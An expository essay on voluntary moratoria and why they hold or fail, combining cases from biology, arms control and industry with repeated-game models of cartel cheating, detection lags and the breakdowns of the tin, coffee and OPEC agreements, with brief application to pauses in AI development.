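# Voluntary moratoria in science, arms and industry, and whether they survived competition

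## What a voluntary moratorium is and what can end it

A moratorium is a temporary or provisional suspension of a specified activity. It is voluntary when the participants adopt it themselves and no law compels them to. Molecular biologists put off certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974 because they feared what the new organisms might do. Nuclear powers have suspended weapons tests during negotiations. American distillers kept liquor advertisements off radio and television for decades, until the arrangement collapsed in 1996. In each case a rival could have gone ahead first, so people doubt that such restraint can last. Proposals for the states and companies building advanced AI to pause or slow down raise the same doubt.

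The word comes from Roman law, where it meant a deferment of payment that the emperor granted by edict. Scholars have written surprisingly little about the wider modern sense. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, found mostly accounts of single cases, and no earlier study that drew on more than two. They compared twelve. (Their own interest was climate engineering, the deliberate modification of the climate to offset warming.)

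### Scope, parties and termination conditions

Herzog and Parson describe a moratorium by three features: its scope, the parties who adopt it and whom it binds, and its termination conditions.

A moratorium's scope is hard to define when the dangerous version of an activity differs from the harmless one only in degree. With gene splicing, the main danger was escape from the laboratory, and researchers could study containment without doing the risky experiments. Climate engineering, however, ranges continuously from a small test spray to a planetary programme, and researchers can learn little about the large intervention except by running progressively larger tests. Too wide a scope therefore blocks the research that would justify lifting the moratorium.

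The wording can also cover things its drafters did not have in mind. Cook-Deegan (1997), in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, describes how German lawmakers had criminalized inherited changes to human DNA when the debate was about gene splicing. In 1995, researchers proposed moving the nucleus of a woman's egg into a donor's egg so that her child would not inherit her mitochondrial disease. The procedure involved no gene splicing but was very likely still a crime in Germany.

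A group that binds only itself usually has few ways to enforce the agreement beyond moral pressure, which may have no effect on outsiders who could do the activity but never joined. A government or funder that restrains others can use money, licences and law.

A termination condition can be a date, an event in the world or a decision rule, such as a majority vote at an annual meeting. Often nobody can state it precisely. The Overshoot Commission proposed a moratorium on large-scale climate interventions with no time limit, to last until there is enough knowledge and an adequate framework of governance. According to Legal Planet's *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering* (2023), this is about as good as such a condition can be, since no one can codify these standards in advance. That is reasonable, but two parties can then disagree in good faith about whether the condition has been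 met. The moratorium on mining in Antarctica handles its ending more carefully. A proposal to lift it triggers five more years of delay, so that states can negotiate new rules before mining begins.

### Bans, regulations and funding pauses

A ban has no built-in end, and a regulation lets the activity continue under conditions. In practice, people often confuse a moratorium with one or the other. Cook-Deegan remarks that "moratorium" sometimes means "a ban I don't want to call a ban". The US Congress, for instance, limited federal money for embryo research through spending laws that lapse every year, though it plainly intended the limits to last. The European Union, by contrast, presented a moratorium as regulation. Twelve member states announced in 1999 that they would suspend new authorisations of genetically modified organisms, and approvals resumed only in 2004, but the official position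 was that there had been only careful assessment and never a moratorium.

A funding pause is a funder's decision to stop paying for an activity, which remains legal for anyone with other money. The US government drifted into one in 1980, when it did not renew the only board that could approve federal grants for research on in vitro fertilisation. Private clinics continued with patients' fees and donations. By 1988 Congress's technology office had concluded that the government had given up its most direct means of influencing the field. Cook-Deegan adds that the government could no longer even monitor the work.

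The National Bioethics Advisory Commission (NBAC), a US federal body, had to choose among these instruments in 1997, after the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep. *Legal and Policy Considerations*, a chapter of NBAC's report on human cloning, gives two reasons in favor of a voluntary moratorium. Self-imposed moratoria have historically met less resistance than government prohibitions, and they may last longer because courts are readier to strike down a state's restriction on personal choices than a private one. But NBAC also cited an estimate that at least ten American fertility clinics already had the technology, and observed that some professional will try to provide a new service if customers will pay well for it. A statute could impose real penalties on those clinics, but it would be hard to repeal when the science changed. NBAC therefore wanted any statute to include a sunset clause, under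 which the prohibition expires after a set period or when a review body recommends it.

### Three purposes

Herzog and Parson sort their twelve cases by the moratorium's purpose. Risk-management moratoria buy time to study and control a serious and poorly understood danger. Their scope must stop the risky work but allow the research, and their termination conditions must be strict enough to convince outsiders that the danger has really been assessed. The people doing the activity may support such a pause because they share the concern, or because they expect outsiders to impose something worse. Herzog and Parson do not require supporters to have the first motive.

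Bargaining moratoria suspend acts that each party finds tempting but that would wreck a negotiation, such as testing a weapon during talks about a test ban. The parties know their interests fairly well and expect some agreement to benefit them all. The moratorium has to cover whatever the other parties would find provocative, be reasonably even-handed, and last long enough for them to reach a deal. The parties were states in every bargaining case among the twelve. Herzog and Parson suspect that this reflects how they chose the cases, and that businesses could use bargaining moratoria too.

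Principled-conflict moratoria are partial victories for people who think the activity is wrong whatever its consequences, so no risk assessment will satisfy them. The whaling regime's scientific committee has repeatedly reported that whalers could hunt some species without risk of extinction, and opponents of whaling have responded by attacking its methods. Herzog and Parson conjecture that the people who do the activity never support this kind of moratorium, so an outside authority has to impose it. If they are right, a voluntary moratorium must be based on risk management or bargaining, and it becomes fragile when the other parties discover that some of its supporters wanted a permanent ban all along.

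### Why a willing party may still defect

Suppose two laboratories both consider an experiment too dangerous to run this year, and each would rather both waited than both ran it. If one waits, the other can run it and publish first. If one runs it, the other gains no safety by waiting and loses priority. Running the experiment is therefore the better choice for each laboratory, whatever it expects of its rival, and both may run an experiment that both would have given up. This can happen even if neither is greedy or dishonest about its concerns, as long as each considers what the other might do.

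This is a collective-action problem, and a moratorium eases it by coordinating the choices and putting pressure on the reluctant. Repeated dealings also help if a defector expects to lose more later than it gains now. The payoffs can change too. In general, a party is less tempted to go ahead when it expects to bear more of the harm itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that under certain conditions a state's self-interest favours a moratorium on superintelligent AI, contrary to the common assumption that the United States would simply fall behind if it stopped work while China continued.

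Outsiders make matters worse because the agreement leaves them with less competition. A commentary in Just Security warned that a proposed moratorium on solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) might constrain only the states, funders and scientists already inclined to behave responsibly.

### What it means to survive

People who say that a moratorium "survived" may mean different things. They may mean that nobody defected, although several parties had something to gain. They may mean that a few defected and the rest held, which may be good enough or disastrous, depending on the activity. One oil producer pumping above its quota does limited damage, but a single release of an organism that can spread may defeat the whole purpose of a moratorium. They may also mean that the moratorium ended as planned, which is a success, or that nobody wanted to do the activity anyway.

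Compliance alone cannot rule out that last possibility. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, illustrate this with a story about school orchestras. A school board member finds that her district's orchestras make no more mistakes than those next door, despite a 75 percent cut in rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that her orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they tend to sign ones they can keep easily. Downs and colleagues therefore measure an agreement by its "depth", meaning how far it moves the parties from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements are harder to enforce. In their model of two states cutting tariffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation sustains a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent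 retaliation cannot sustain a cut much above 37 percent.

Depth depends on a guess about what would have happened without the agreement, and that guess can be very uncertain. Cook-Deegan saw no pressing clinical or practical need for human cloning in 1997, so a decade of restraint by ordinary doctors would have been little evidence of how strong their promises were. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* tries to filter out such cases by collecting only those in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology and held back because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. The requirement of substantial value is useful here, but the requirement about harms is too narrow for studying moratoria among competitors. It would exclude a government that stops testing weapons to protect its own security and a company that holds back to avoid a new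 law.

### Cook-Deegan's answer

NBAC commissioned Cook-Deegan's paper to find out whether research moratoria work. He reviewed the American record on fetal research, gene splicing and gene therapy, and concluded that moratoria "work well in general", though isolated individuals may violate them. He knew of no violation during the voluntary phase of the gene-splicing moratorium, but counted two after federal guidelines replaced it. One, by researchers in San Francisco, was inadvertent. In the other, in 1980, Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without his university's approval. Cline gave up his department chair and lost several grants.

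Cook-Deegan thought scientists complied at first because they feared the hazard, and later because they saw that they could lose the public's trust if someone broke the rules. He believed there would have been more breaches if the rules had been more burdensome or scientifically suspect. He compared the pause to a caution flag in a motor race, because drivers will hold position for a few laps but will not accept a permanent limit on the engine.

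His verdict is probably right about the cases he had, but they offer little support for *voluntary* restraint. Most of his evidence concerns federal rules enforced through grants, and funders and a university punished Cline. His remaining evidence is one short episode in one scientific community. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, was even more cautious in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* (2015). Writing about the model in which scientists pause and call a meeting, as the gene splicers did at Asilomar in California, he found that a couple of examples did not allow any conclusion about its effectiveness.

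### Which cases people remember

Adding more cases does not help, because they are not a fair sample. Herzog and Parson chose twelve moratoria that had been enacted, had stirred significant debate and were well documented by other scholars. Those criteria are sensible for studying how moratoria work, but the resulting sample cannot show how often attempts fail before a moratorium begins. Herzog and Parson counted eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering alone, and none of those is among their twelve cases.

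Matthijs Maas describes an opposite bias in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He argues that people remember the failures of arms control and forget the weapons nobody built. By his count, states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. He says later observers tend to assume that an abandoned technology was never viable, even where treaty commitments or worries about risk had stopped it. Maas concedes that the motives are often hard to recover, and many of his examples ended mainly because of cost or bureaucratic infighting. The examples show that technologies are less inevitable than they look, but they are weaker evidence that rivals can keep a promise to each other.

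Secret defections are also missing from the record. The San Francisco breach took place early in 1977, but the public learned of it only that September, from a reporter at *Science*.

### Five questions

Telling a moratorium that held under strain from one that nobody tested takes five pieces of information.

1. Whom did it bind, and who stood outside? A promise by everyone able to do the activity is worth far more than a promise by the most scrupulous half.

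2. What did waiting cost? The cost of waiting can be money, knowledge, priority or security, and it can rise. Cook-Deegan noted that the hazards of gene splicing came to look more speculative just as its power became more apparent.

3. Could others see a breach, and how soon? The detection lag, the time between a defection and the moment others notice and respond, matters as much as detection itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development between the United States and China during which computing power keeps growing, so that a secret project would need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. With one set of assumed values, voluntary cooperation lasts through month 18.9. The plan under study calls for five years.

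4. Who could punish a breach, and would they? NBAC found the likely enforcers against a rogue cloning clinic unimpressive. State licensing boards were not vigorous, and the parents with the clearest right to sue would be the very people who had asked for the service.

5. What was supposed to end it? A vague condition can leave restraint in place long after its reasons have gone, and the Just Security commentary adds that people tend to remember moratoria as stricter than their actual terms. But an overdue ending is not always a failure. In 2016 Herzog and Parson could report that every nuclear-armed state except North Korea was still observing a moratorium on tests, although no treaty banning all nuclear tests had entered into force.

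## When cheating on an agreement to hold back pays

Two laboratories that compete only once may both run an experiment even though both would prefer that neither did. Rivals who expect to meet again have more to lose by going ahead, and simple algebra shows when that is enough to restrain them. Economists have worked this out most fully for cartels, groups of competing producers who agree to limit output or fix prices. They use repeated games, models in which the same parties face the same choice in every period and can react to what the others did earlier.

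### The basic condition

Suppose N producers sell the same good and have the same costs. As long as they all keep to an agreed price, they earn a joint profit of 1 in each period and split it equally. Any one producer can cut its price slightly, win all the customers and take the whole profit. The others notice at the end of the period. After that, the producers no longer trust each other, and competition drives everyone's profit to zero for good.

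How much the later loss matters depends on the discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a party values next period's gain relative to the same gain today. If d is 0.9, a profit of 1 is worth 0.9 when it comes next period and 0.81 when it comes the period after. Holding back for ever is therefore worth

(1/N) × (1 + d + d² + ...) = (1/N) / (1 − d)

while cheating is worth 1 now and nothing later. Holding back is at least as good when

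d ≥ 1 − 1/N

Two producers need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain cooperation, and five need at least 0.8. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) explain that adding producers makes cooperation harder because each gets a smaller share by cooperating and can gain a larger one by cheating. They also express the condition in terms of interest rates, with two producers able to cooperate at any rate up to 100 percent per period and three only up to 50 percent.

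Now suppose that the others take T periods to notice. The cheat collects the whole profit T times, and the same steps lead to

d^T ≥ 1 − 1/N

With five producers and a detection lag of four periods, d must be at least the fourth root of 0.8, or about 0.95.

| Number of parties | Others notice after 1 period | After 4 periods | After 12 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
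| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

None of this depends on prices. Let C be what a party gets per period while everyone holds back, G what it gets while cheating unnoticed, and B what it gets after the agreement breaks down. It will hold back if

d^T ≥ (G − C) / (G − B)

The top of the fraction is what a party gives up by waiting, and the bottom is what a cheat loses once the others respond. In the cartel, G is 1, C is 1/N and B is 0.

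A group that meets the condition can still fail to cooperate, because cheating remains each party's best choice if everyone expects the others to cheat. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory is little help in predicting which outcome a given industry will reach.

The agreement must also have no known last period. In a known last period everybody cheats, because nobody can be punished afterwards. The threat of punishment then cannot deter cheating in the period before, and so on back to the start. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) applies this reasoning to a fifteen-round game, and notes that cooperation can be rational again if the players do not know which round is the last. It also cites trials in which people who knew when the game would end cooperated often in early rounds and stopped towards the end, so the effect is milder in practice than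 in theory. A moratorium with a fixed end date runs this risk unless the parties will still have dealings that matter to them afterwards.

### Breaches nobody sees

Taken literally, the condition is easy to meet. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, five producers could keep to their agreement even if cheating went unnoticed for more than two years. Yet accounts of cartels describe many agreements that collapsed because of secret price cuts. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, explained this as a problem of information. He took it as an axiom that people must enforce any agreement that it pays to break. In his account, enforcement consists mostly of detecting cheating, because rivals will match a price cut once they know of it.

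Repeated small breaches of an agreement are more likely to be discovered than a single large one. If a rival has a 1 percent chance of hearing about any one secret discount, it has a 63 percent chance of hearing about at least one when the cheat gives discounts to 100 customers, and is nearly certain to at 1,000. Stigler therefore expected cartel members to keep to the agreed price with small buyers but undercut it for large ones. A single secret experiment resembles a discount to one large buyer because rivals have few chances to detect it.

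When rivals have no direct evidence of cheating, they have to infer it from lost business. Stigler calculated how much a cheat could gain before its rival had reason to be suspicious. With two sellers and twenty buyers who return to their usual seller 95 percent of the time, the cheat can add 6.9 percent to its sales. With 400 such buyers it can add only 1.5 percent, because random changes in sales even out over more buyers. The total gain from cheating rises roughly in proportion to the number of rivals, since the cheat can take a few customers from each.

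Stigler wrote that a group that knows its policing is weak must either set prices only a little above the competitive level or limit the agreement to areas where it can catch cheats. An agreement may therefore last because its members, unable to watch each other, agreed on very little. Downs and colleagues call such an agreement shallow.

Later work also suggests that the lag matters. In *Test-then-Punish* (2026), players run statistical tests on each other's conduct, and whether they are patient enough again depends on the discount factor raised to the power of the detection time. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) describes earlier work by Friedman and colleagues on a game in which players could change their choice at any moment. Mutual cooperation increased as reactions became faster.

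### Breakdowns without a breach

*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) uses a dice game to explain why cartel members struggle to tell cheating from bad luck. A gambler who loses 20 rounds out of 50, when chance predicts 15, may simply be unlucky. Bad luck is a much less likely explanation for losing 400 out of 1,000 at the same odds. Cartel members can wait for more evidence, but then they take longer to detect cheating.

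Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel whose members see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean that someone overproduced or that demand was weak. The firms agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market falls below it, they all compete for a fixed number of periods before going back to restricting output. In this model no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows that the low price came from weak demand. They still go through with the price war, because overproducing would carry no penalty if they did not respond to low prices.

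In a simpler version by Ivaldi and colleagues, two producers each see only their own sales. In some periods demand vanishes, so a producer that sells nothing cannot tell whether its rival undercut it. If d is 0.9 and demand vanishes in one period out of ten, a two-period price war is enough to deter cheating, and the producers spend about a sixth of the time in price wars. If demand vanishes in three periods out of ten, each war has to last four periods, and wars take up more than half the time. If demand vanishes more than half the time, price wars cannot deter cheating, however patient the producers are.

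Green and Porter argued that a cartel can survive repeated price collapses, which were commonly seen as a series of failed attempts to form one. Likewise, a lapse in restraint during a moratorium does not prove that anybody cheated or that the arrangement has failed. Their argument depends on the assumption that members can punish only by competing with everyone at once. A group that can punish one suspect alone should be able to avoid some of the harm of competing with everyone.

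### Booms, unequal rivals and outsiders

The temptation to cheat can also change from one period to the next. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, studied cartels whose members can all see the current state of demand. In a boom, a cheat captures an unusually large market, but the punishment comes later, when demand will probably be closer to average. In an example from Ivaldi and colleagues, demand is equally likely to be above or below average by the same amount. If that amount is 50 percent, two producers need a discount factor of 0.6 instead of 0.5 to hold the full price in good periods.

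The cartel need not collapse during a boom. Rotemberg and Saloner found that its best course is to lower the price until cheating no longer pays, so members still hold back, but less than before. In Green and Porter's model, by contrast, prices fall when demand is weak. The models differ in what the members can see, and both patterns could occur in the same industry at different times. Steady growth, unlike a boom, makes restraint easier because future profits outweigh current ones. A moratorium is therefore in danger when going ahead is worth much more now than it will be later, such as in the last months before someone else is likely to get there first.

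Unequal costs make a price war a weaker punishment for the cheaper producer. Suppose customers will pay up to 10 for a good that one producer can make for 4 and the other for 5.5. In a price war, the cheaper producer can sell at just under 5.5 and earn nearly 1.5 on each unit. It needs a discount factor of 0.67 to stay in the agreement, while its rival needs only 0.5. If the rival's cost is 7 or more, the cheaper producer does at least as well from the war as from half the sales at the cartel price, and no discount factor below 1 will keep it in the agreement. Ivaldi and colleagues suggest giving the stronger party a larger share. With costs of 4 and 5.5, a 57 percent share for the cheaper producer lowers the discount factor it needs to 0.57 and raises its rival's to the same level.

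Outsiders make cooperation harder because they reduce the future profit a member would lose by cheating, while the gain from cheating stays the same. If an outsider has an even chance in each period of entering briefly and competing the profit away, two members need a d of at least 0.67 instead of 0.5. If the outsider would instead displace them for good, an even chance per period rules out cooperation altogether. A low interest rate is therefore not enough to sustain cooperation. At 10 percent a year d is 0.91, but a one-in-five chance each year that a newcomer wipes out the market lowers the effective figure to 0.73, which is too low for five producers to cooperate.

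### A lead that punishment cannot take back

So far the cheat's gain has ended when the others responded. Suppose instead that it comes out of the detection lag with a lead they cannot close, and that this lead is worth a share B of the prize in every later period. The condition becomes

d^T ≥ (1 − 1/N) / (1 − B)

With five parties and B at 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.89. When B is 0.2, it reaches 1, and no party with a discount factor below 1 will hold back. Patience stops helping to sustain the agreement once the lead is worth as much as a fair share under it, because a patient party also values the lead more. With many parties the fair share is small, so a small lasting lead is enough to make cheating pay even for patient parties.

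Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, with AI developers in mind. Two firms each choose how fast to advance, from standing still to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace below full speed. A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. Each firm sees the other's progress only after a fixed delay.

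A firm that cheats by running at full speed pulls ahead during the lag before its rival, which is keeping to the safe pace, finds out. The rival can then run at full speed too, but the gap never closes because both now move equally fast. Fudenberg and Koh find three outcomes, depending on the level of risk. If the risk is low, no agreement holds, however short the lag. If it is high enough, restraint is possible at any lag, because each firm prefers safety whatever the other has done. At levels in between, restraint can last only if the lag is short enough.

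If the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, patience does not affect which of these outcomes occurs. It does affect the longest tolerable lag in the middle case, but only up to a point. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, safety advances at half of full speed, and the disaster risk is 0.75 per unit of time. Fudenberg and Koh's formula then gives a longest lag of 0.27 time units at a discount rate of 3 (a high rate means impatience) and 0.63 at a rate of 1.5. As the discount rate falls towards 1, the lowest their model allows, the longest lag approaches 1.15. In an ordinary cartel, by contrast, sufficiently patient members can tolerate a lag of any length. These numbers mean nothing outside the model, but the reason for the ceiling, that the punishment comes too late to remove what the cheat has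 gained, is general.

The theorems showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation do not cover this situation. Renault and Ziliotto (2014), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, explain that the versions for changing circumstances in effect exclude games that can lock the players permanently into outcomes with different payoffs. They construct a small game with irreversible moves in which an equal split is possible at discount factors of exactly 0.5, about 0.71, about 0.79 and so on up towards 1, but at no value in between. Making the players slightly more patient can therefore make an equal split impossible.

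Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) makes a similar argument about states, that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war, including where one side would gain an advantage by attacking first. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe the dilemma as a choice between striking first and letting the advantage pass to the opponent.

### Research communities and states

The basic condition assumes that a fixed number of equal parties compete for the same prize in every period. It also assumes that they all recognise a breach after a known delay and are willing to punish it, and that each party acts as a single decision-maker and cares only about its own payoff.

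Science breaks several of these assumptions. Credit for a discovery goes permanently to whoever publishes first, so a lead usually lasts. A field may also contain hundreds of laboratories able to do the work. If these were the only factors, hardly any scientific moratorium would hold. But a scientist who wants credit has to publish, and publishing reveals the breach. Colleagues and funders can then punish only the offender, as they did with Martin Cline, without abandoning the moratorium. A scientist who is afraid of the experiment also gains less by running it, and is not tempted to cheat if G falls below C. These restraints are much weaker on someone who wants the result for private use or for sale.

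States fit the model better in one respect, because there are often only two or three parties and they expect to deal with each other for decades. But their officials may be less patient than this suggests, because they can leave office before a breach has consequences. Retaliation is also less certain than in a cartel, because a state that answers a breach by resuming the activity brings back the danger it wanted to avoid. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a government retaliates only if recovering its position is worth the added cost and risk.

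Verification is expensive for states as well. In that model's example, halving the cost of monitoring makes cooperation last about 13 months longer, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Those figures count only the resources that monitoring uses. They leave out the risk that the openness needed to reassure a rival could also expose a state to attack, which the political scientists Coe and Vaynman consider the main reason arms control is rare.

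## How production cartels and commodity agreements broke down

Economists have studied several hundred cartels closely enough to say how long they lasted and, for many, what ended them. Secret cheating, which Stigler considered the main danger, ended fewer cartels than new competitors, open disputes over market shares and prosecution did.

### How long cartels last

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews decades of research on private cartels. Across the large samples, the average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years, and the standard deviation from 2.4 to 6.3 years. Many cartels collapsed within a year, many others lasted between five and ten years, and a few lasted for decades. The review also covers case studies of fifty cartels in nineteen industries. The median duration in these studies was six years, but a few extremely long-lived cartels raised the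 average to fourteen. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before its first breakdown.

Two later studies by Levenstein and Suslow gave similar figures. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010) examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990, and found that they lasted 8.1 years on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (2015) found an average of 6.15 years for 524 cartels prosecuted in the United States between 1961 and 2013.

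These averages are probably too high for cartels in general. A cartel that fell apart after two meetings seldom faced prosecution or left records for historians. Some cartels also existed formally for years with little effect on prices.

### What ended them

The table shows how often each cause ended a cartel in five samples of international cartels. Eckbo, Griffin and Suslow compiled the first four, which are mostly from before 1960.

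| Sample | Cheating or disagreement | Outsiders or substitute products | Wars and other outside shocks | Prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, first sample (23 cartels) | 43% | 26% | 30% | – |
| Eckbo, second sample (29) | 59% | 41% | – | – |
| Griffin (54) | 33% | 33% | 50% | counted under shocks |
| Suslow (71) | 24% | 15% | 42% | 18% |
| Levenstein and Suslow (81) | 7% | 9% | – | 81% |

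Griffin's figures add up to more than 100 percent because he gave some cartels several causes.

The first column of the table combines cheating, in which a member secretly sells too much, with open disputes over how to divide the market after conditions change. In the single-industry studies, which separate the two, Levenstein and Suslow found that cheating ended only three of the fifty cartels, while failed bargaining ended about a quarter and outsiders just over a third.

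Cheating could still do harm. Successful cartels worked hard to detect it, so it rarely got far enough to destroy them. Industries in which nobody could police an agreement may never have formed a lasting cartel, and would then be missing from the count.

The causes of breakdown also overlap. Before the First World War, the American company Dow had an agreement with German bromine producers that reserved certain markets for the Germans. When the war stopped the Germans from exporting, they could no longer punish Dow, and Dow began selling in their markets. A historian could attribute the breakdown to the war or to cheating.

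Prosecution is also an ambiguous cause of breakdown, because in 17 of the 81 recent cases a member confessed in return for amnesty, which is a form of defection. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, already under investigation for fixing vitamin prices, told the authorities about a second cartel in methionine, a feed additive. That cartel had already stopped being profitable because Monsanto, a large and growing producer, refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc did not report a third cartel, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole world market.

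Outside producers can break a cartel very quickly. Chinese producers had 3 percent of the world market for vitamin B6 in 1991 and 48 percent in 1993. The cartel's members abandoned it in 1994.

### What durable cartels had in common

A third of the 81 cartels had a plan for compensating members that sold less than their allotted share. At any given age, these cartels were about 86 percent less likely than similar ones to break up of their own accord, a category that includes voluntary confessions. In the citric acid cartel, which had such a plan, members reported their sales every month, and a company that exceeded its quota had to buy citric acid the next year from one that had fallen short. This removed most of the gain from overselling. It also covered honest mistakes, since nobody had to prove that the company had meant to cheat.

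Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were about four times as likely to break up as those that did not. Retaliation may not have caused the breakups, because many of these cartels already disagreed fundamentally about prices or shares. But the result fits poorly with Green and Porter's theory, in which occasional price wars keep a cartel alive. Levenstein and Suslow concluded from the older studies that an actual price war, as opposed to the threat of one, is rarely a sign of success.

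Lasting cartels often removed their members' opportunity to cheat. Some sold everything through a joint agency, so that no member could offer a secret discount. Others had their members report to a trade association or an outside accounting firm. In the American sugar industry, the trade association acted as a court where an accused company could prove its innocence. Members usually ignored a violation or matched it without starting a general price war.

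The evidence that impatience breaks up cartels is mixed. When a member earned too little to cover the interest on its debts, the risk of a breakup more than tripled, as the theory predicts for a party that badly needs money now. Market interest rates made no difference among the 81 international cartels, but in the larger American sample, cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high.

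The number of members had no measurable effect on how long the 81 cartels lasted, and two older American studies found that larger cartels lasted longer, although in the simple model adding members makes cooperation harder. Trade associations probably explain part of this, since nearly all the successful cartels with many members relied on one. Prosecutors may also have caught large cartels more easily.

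### Tin

Levenstein and Suslow left out government-run cartels because governments also want economic stability and political influence. Governments ran the agreements on tin, coffee and oil. The tin and coffee agreements included importing countries as well as producers, and their declared purpose was to steady prices.

The International Tin Council, which ran a series of agreements from 1956, set a floor and a ceiling for the price of tin. A manager bought tin for a buffer stock when the price neared the floor and sold from it when the price neared the ceiling. If buying was not enough, the Council could declare a "control period" (DIPublico, *International Tin Agreement (Sixth)*) and limit the total tonnage that members could export, with a quota for each producing country.

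A buffer stock can run out of tin when prices are high and out of money when they are low. The tin ran out repeatedly. According to the Bank of England, the early agreements kept the price above the floor but could not hold it below the ceiling when the market was very tight.

The second problem, production outside the agreement, destroyed the system. The price of tin rose from $3,700 a ton in 1972 to $16,700 in 1981–82, according to The Northern Miner's *The tin metal scheme that went wrong*. These prices encouraged mining in countries outside the agreement, above all Brazil, while demand for tin was falling. Members cut their exports to support the price, and outsiders used the higher price to sell more.

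The manager kept buying to defend the floor, partly with borrowed money. This postponed a choice the members did not want to make between a lower floor and even tighter quotas, and it made the eventual failure much more expensive. On 24 October 1985 the Council announced it could not pay its banks and metal brokers, and it defaulted on almost £900 million, according to *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986). The members had promised to cover its debts only up to fixed amounts.

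Tin cost about $12,800 a ton in 1982–83 and roughly half as much in 1986. The Northern Miner's *Tin price shows steady strength after cartel’s collapse* reported a 1986 average of $2.94 a pound in New York. Thousands of miners lost their jobs.

Competition from non-members and weak demand were the main causes of the breakdown. The floor price encouraged new mines outside the agreement, so stricter enforcement of members' quotas could not have sustained it. *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* concludes that such agreements need realistic prices and control over a high proportion of production. An unrealistically high price weakens that control by reducing the members' share of production.

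### Coffee

Unusually, the International Coffee Agreement relied on importing countries to enforce exporters' quotas. Customs officers in importing member countries were supposed to turn away coffee that arrived without proof that it fell within a quota, so an exporting country could exceed its quota only by selling to countries outside the agreement. Importers paid more for coffee under this system, and enforcement depended on their willingness to keep doing so. The United States, the largest importer, accepted the higher prices partly to support the stability of Latin American governments during the Cold War.

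The coffee quota system needed producers and consumers to agree on prices and shares. When coffee ran short in 1972, the quotas lapsed because the two sides could not agree on a higher price range, as the Bank of England noted. The agreement's members later restored the quotas.

By the late 1980s exporters were selling surplus coffee to non-member countries at steep discounts, and some of it ended up in member markets. The United States objected to the discounts. It also wanted larger quotas for the milder coffees of Central America, which drinkers increasingly preferred, but Brazil would not accept a smaller share. The members failed to agree, and the quotas lapsed in July 1989. The average world price fell from about $1.16 a pound in 1988 to about 72 cents in 1990.

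The coffee agreement broke down mainly over bargaining, without a collapse in total demand. A change in taste made the old export shares look unfair, and discounted sales gave importers a reason to stop enforcing them.

The collapse of the tin agreement in 1985 may also have weakened other commodity agreements, even those with different members and different problems. *International commodity control*, a retrospective on such agreements, argues that producers then became less willing to resolve difficulties within the remaining ones because they had stopped believing that price stabilization could work. Consumer governments also became more suspicious.

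### Oil

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) began assigning production quotas in 1982. Importing countries' customs officers do not enforce these quotas, as they did for coffee. The political scientist Jeff Colgan compared the quotas with monthly output and found that the members' combined production exceeded their quotas 96 percent of the time between 1982 and 2009. The nine main members exceeded theirs by an average of 10 percent, or 1.8 million barrels a day. In *All Time Cheaters versus Cheaters in Distress*, Dibooglu and AlGudhea found that most members overproduced in the medium to long run whether oil prices rose or fell.

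Overproduction alone does not show that the quotas were useless, because members may have expected everyone to exceed them by a tenth and set them lower to allow for it. Colgan therefore also asked how far OPEC changed its members' output from what they would have produced without it, which Downs and colleagues call an agreement's depth. Changes in quotas explained less than 2 percent of the monthly changes in the main members' output. Countries that joined OPEC increased their production about as fast after joining as before. Colgan compared 42 oil-producing countries and found that members extracted their reserves more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once he allowed for factors such as investment risk and oil wealth per person.

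Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that adjusting for investment risk might hide some of OPEC's effect, because a country that has decided to produce less oil has less need to attract investors. He also noted that failing to find a statistically significant effect is different from showing that there is none. Both points are sound and leave room for some influence on output, but they do not show that members kept to their quotas.

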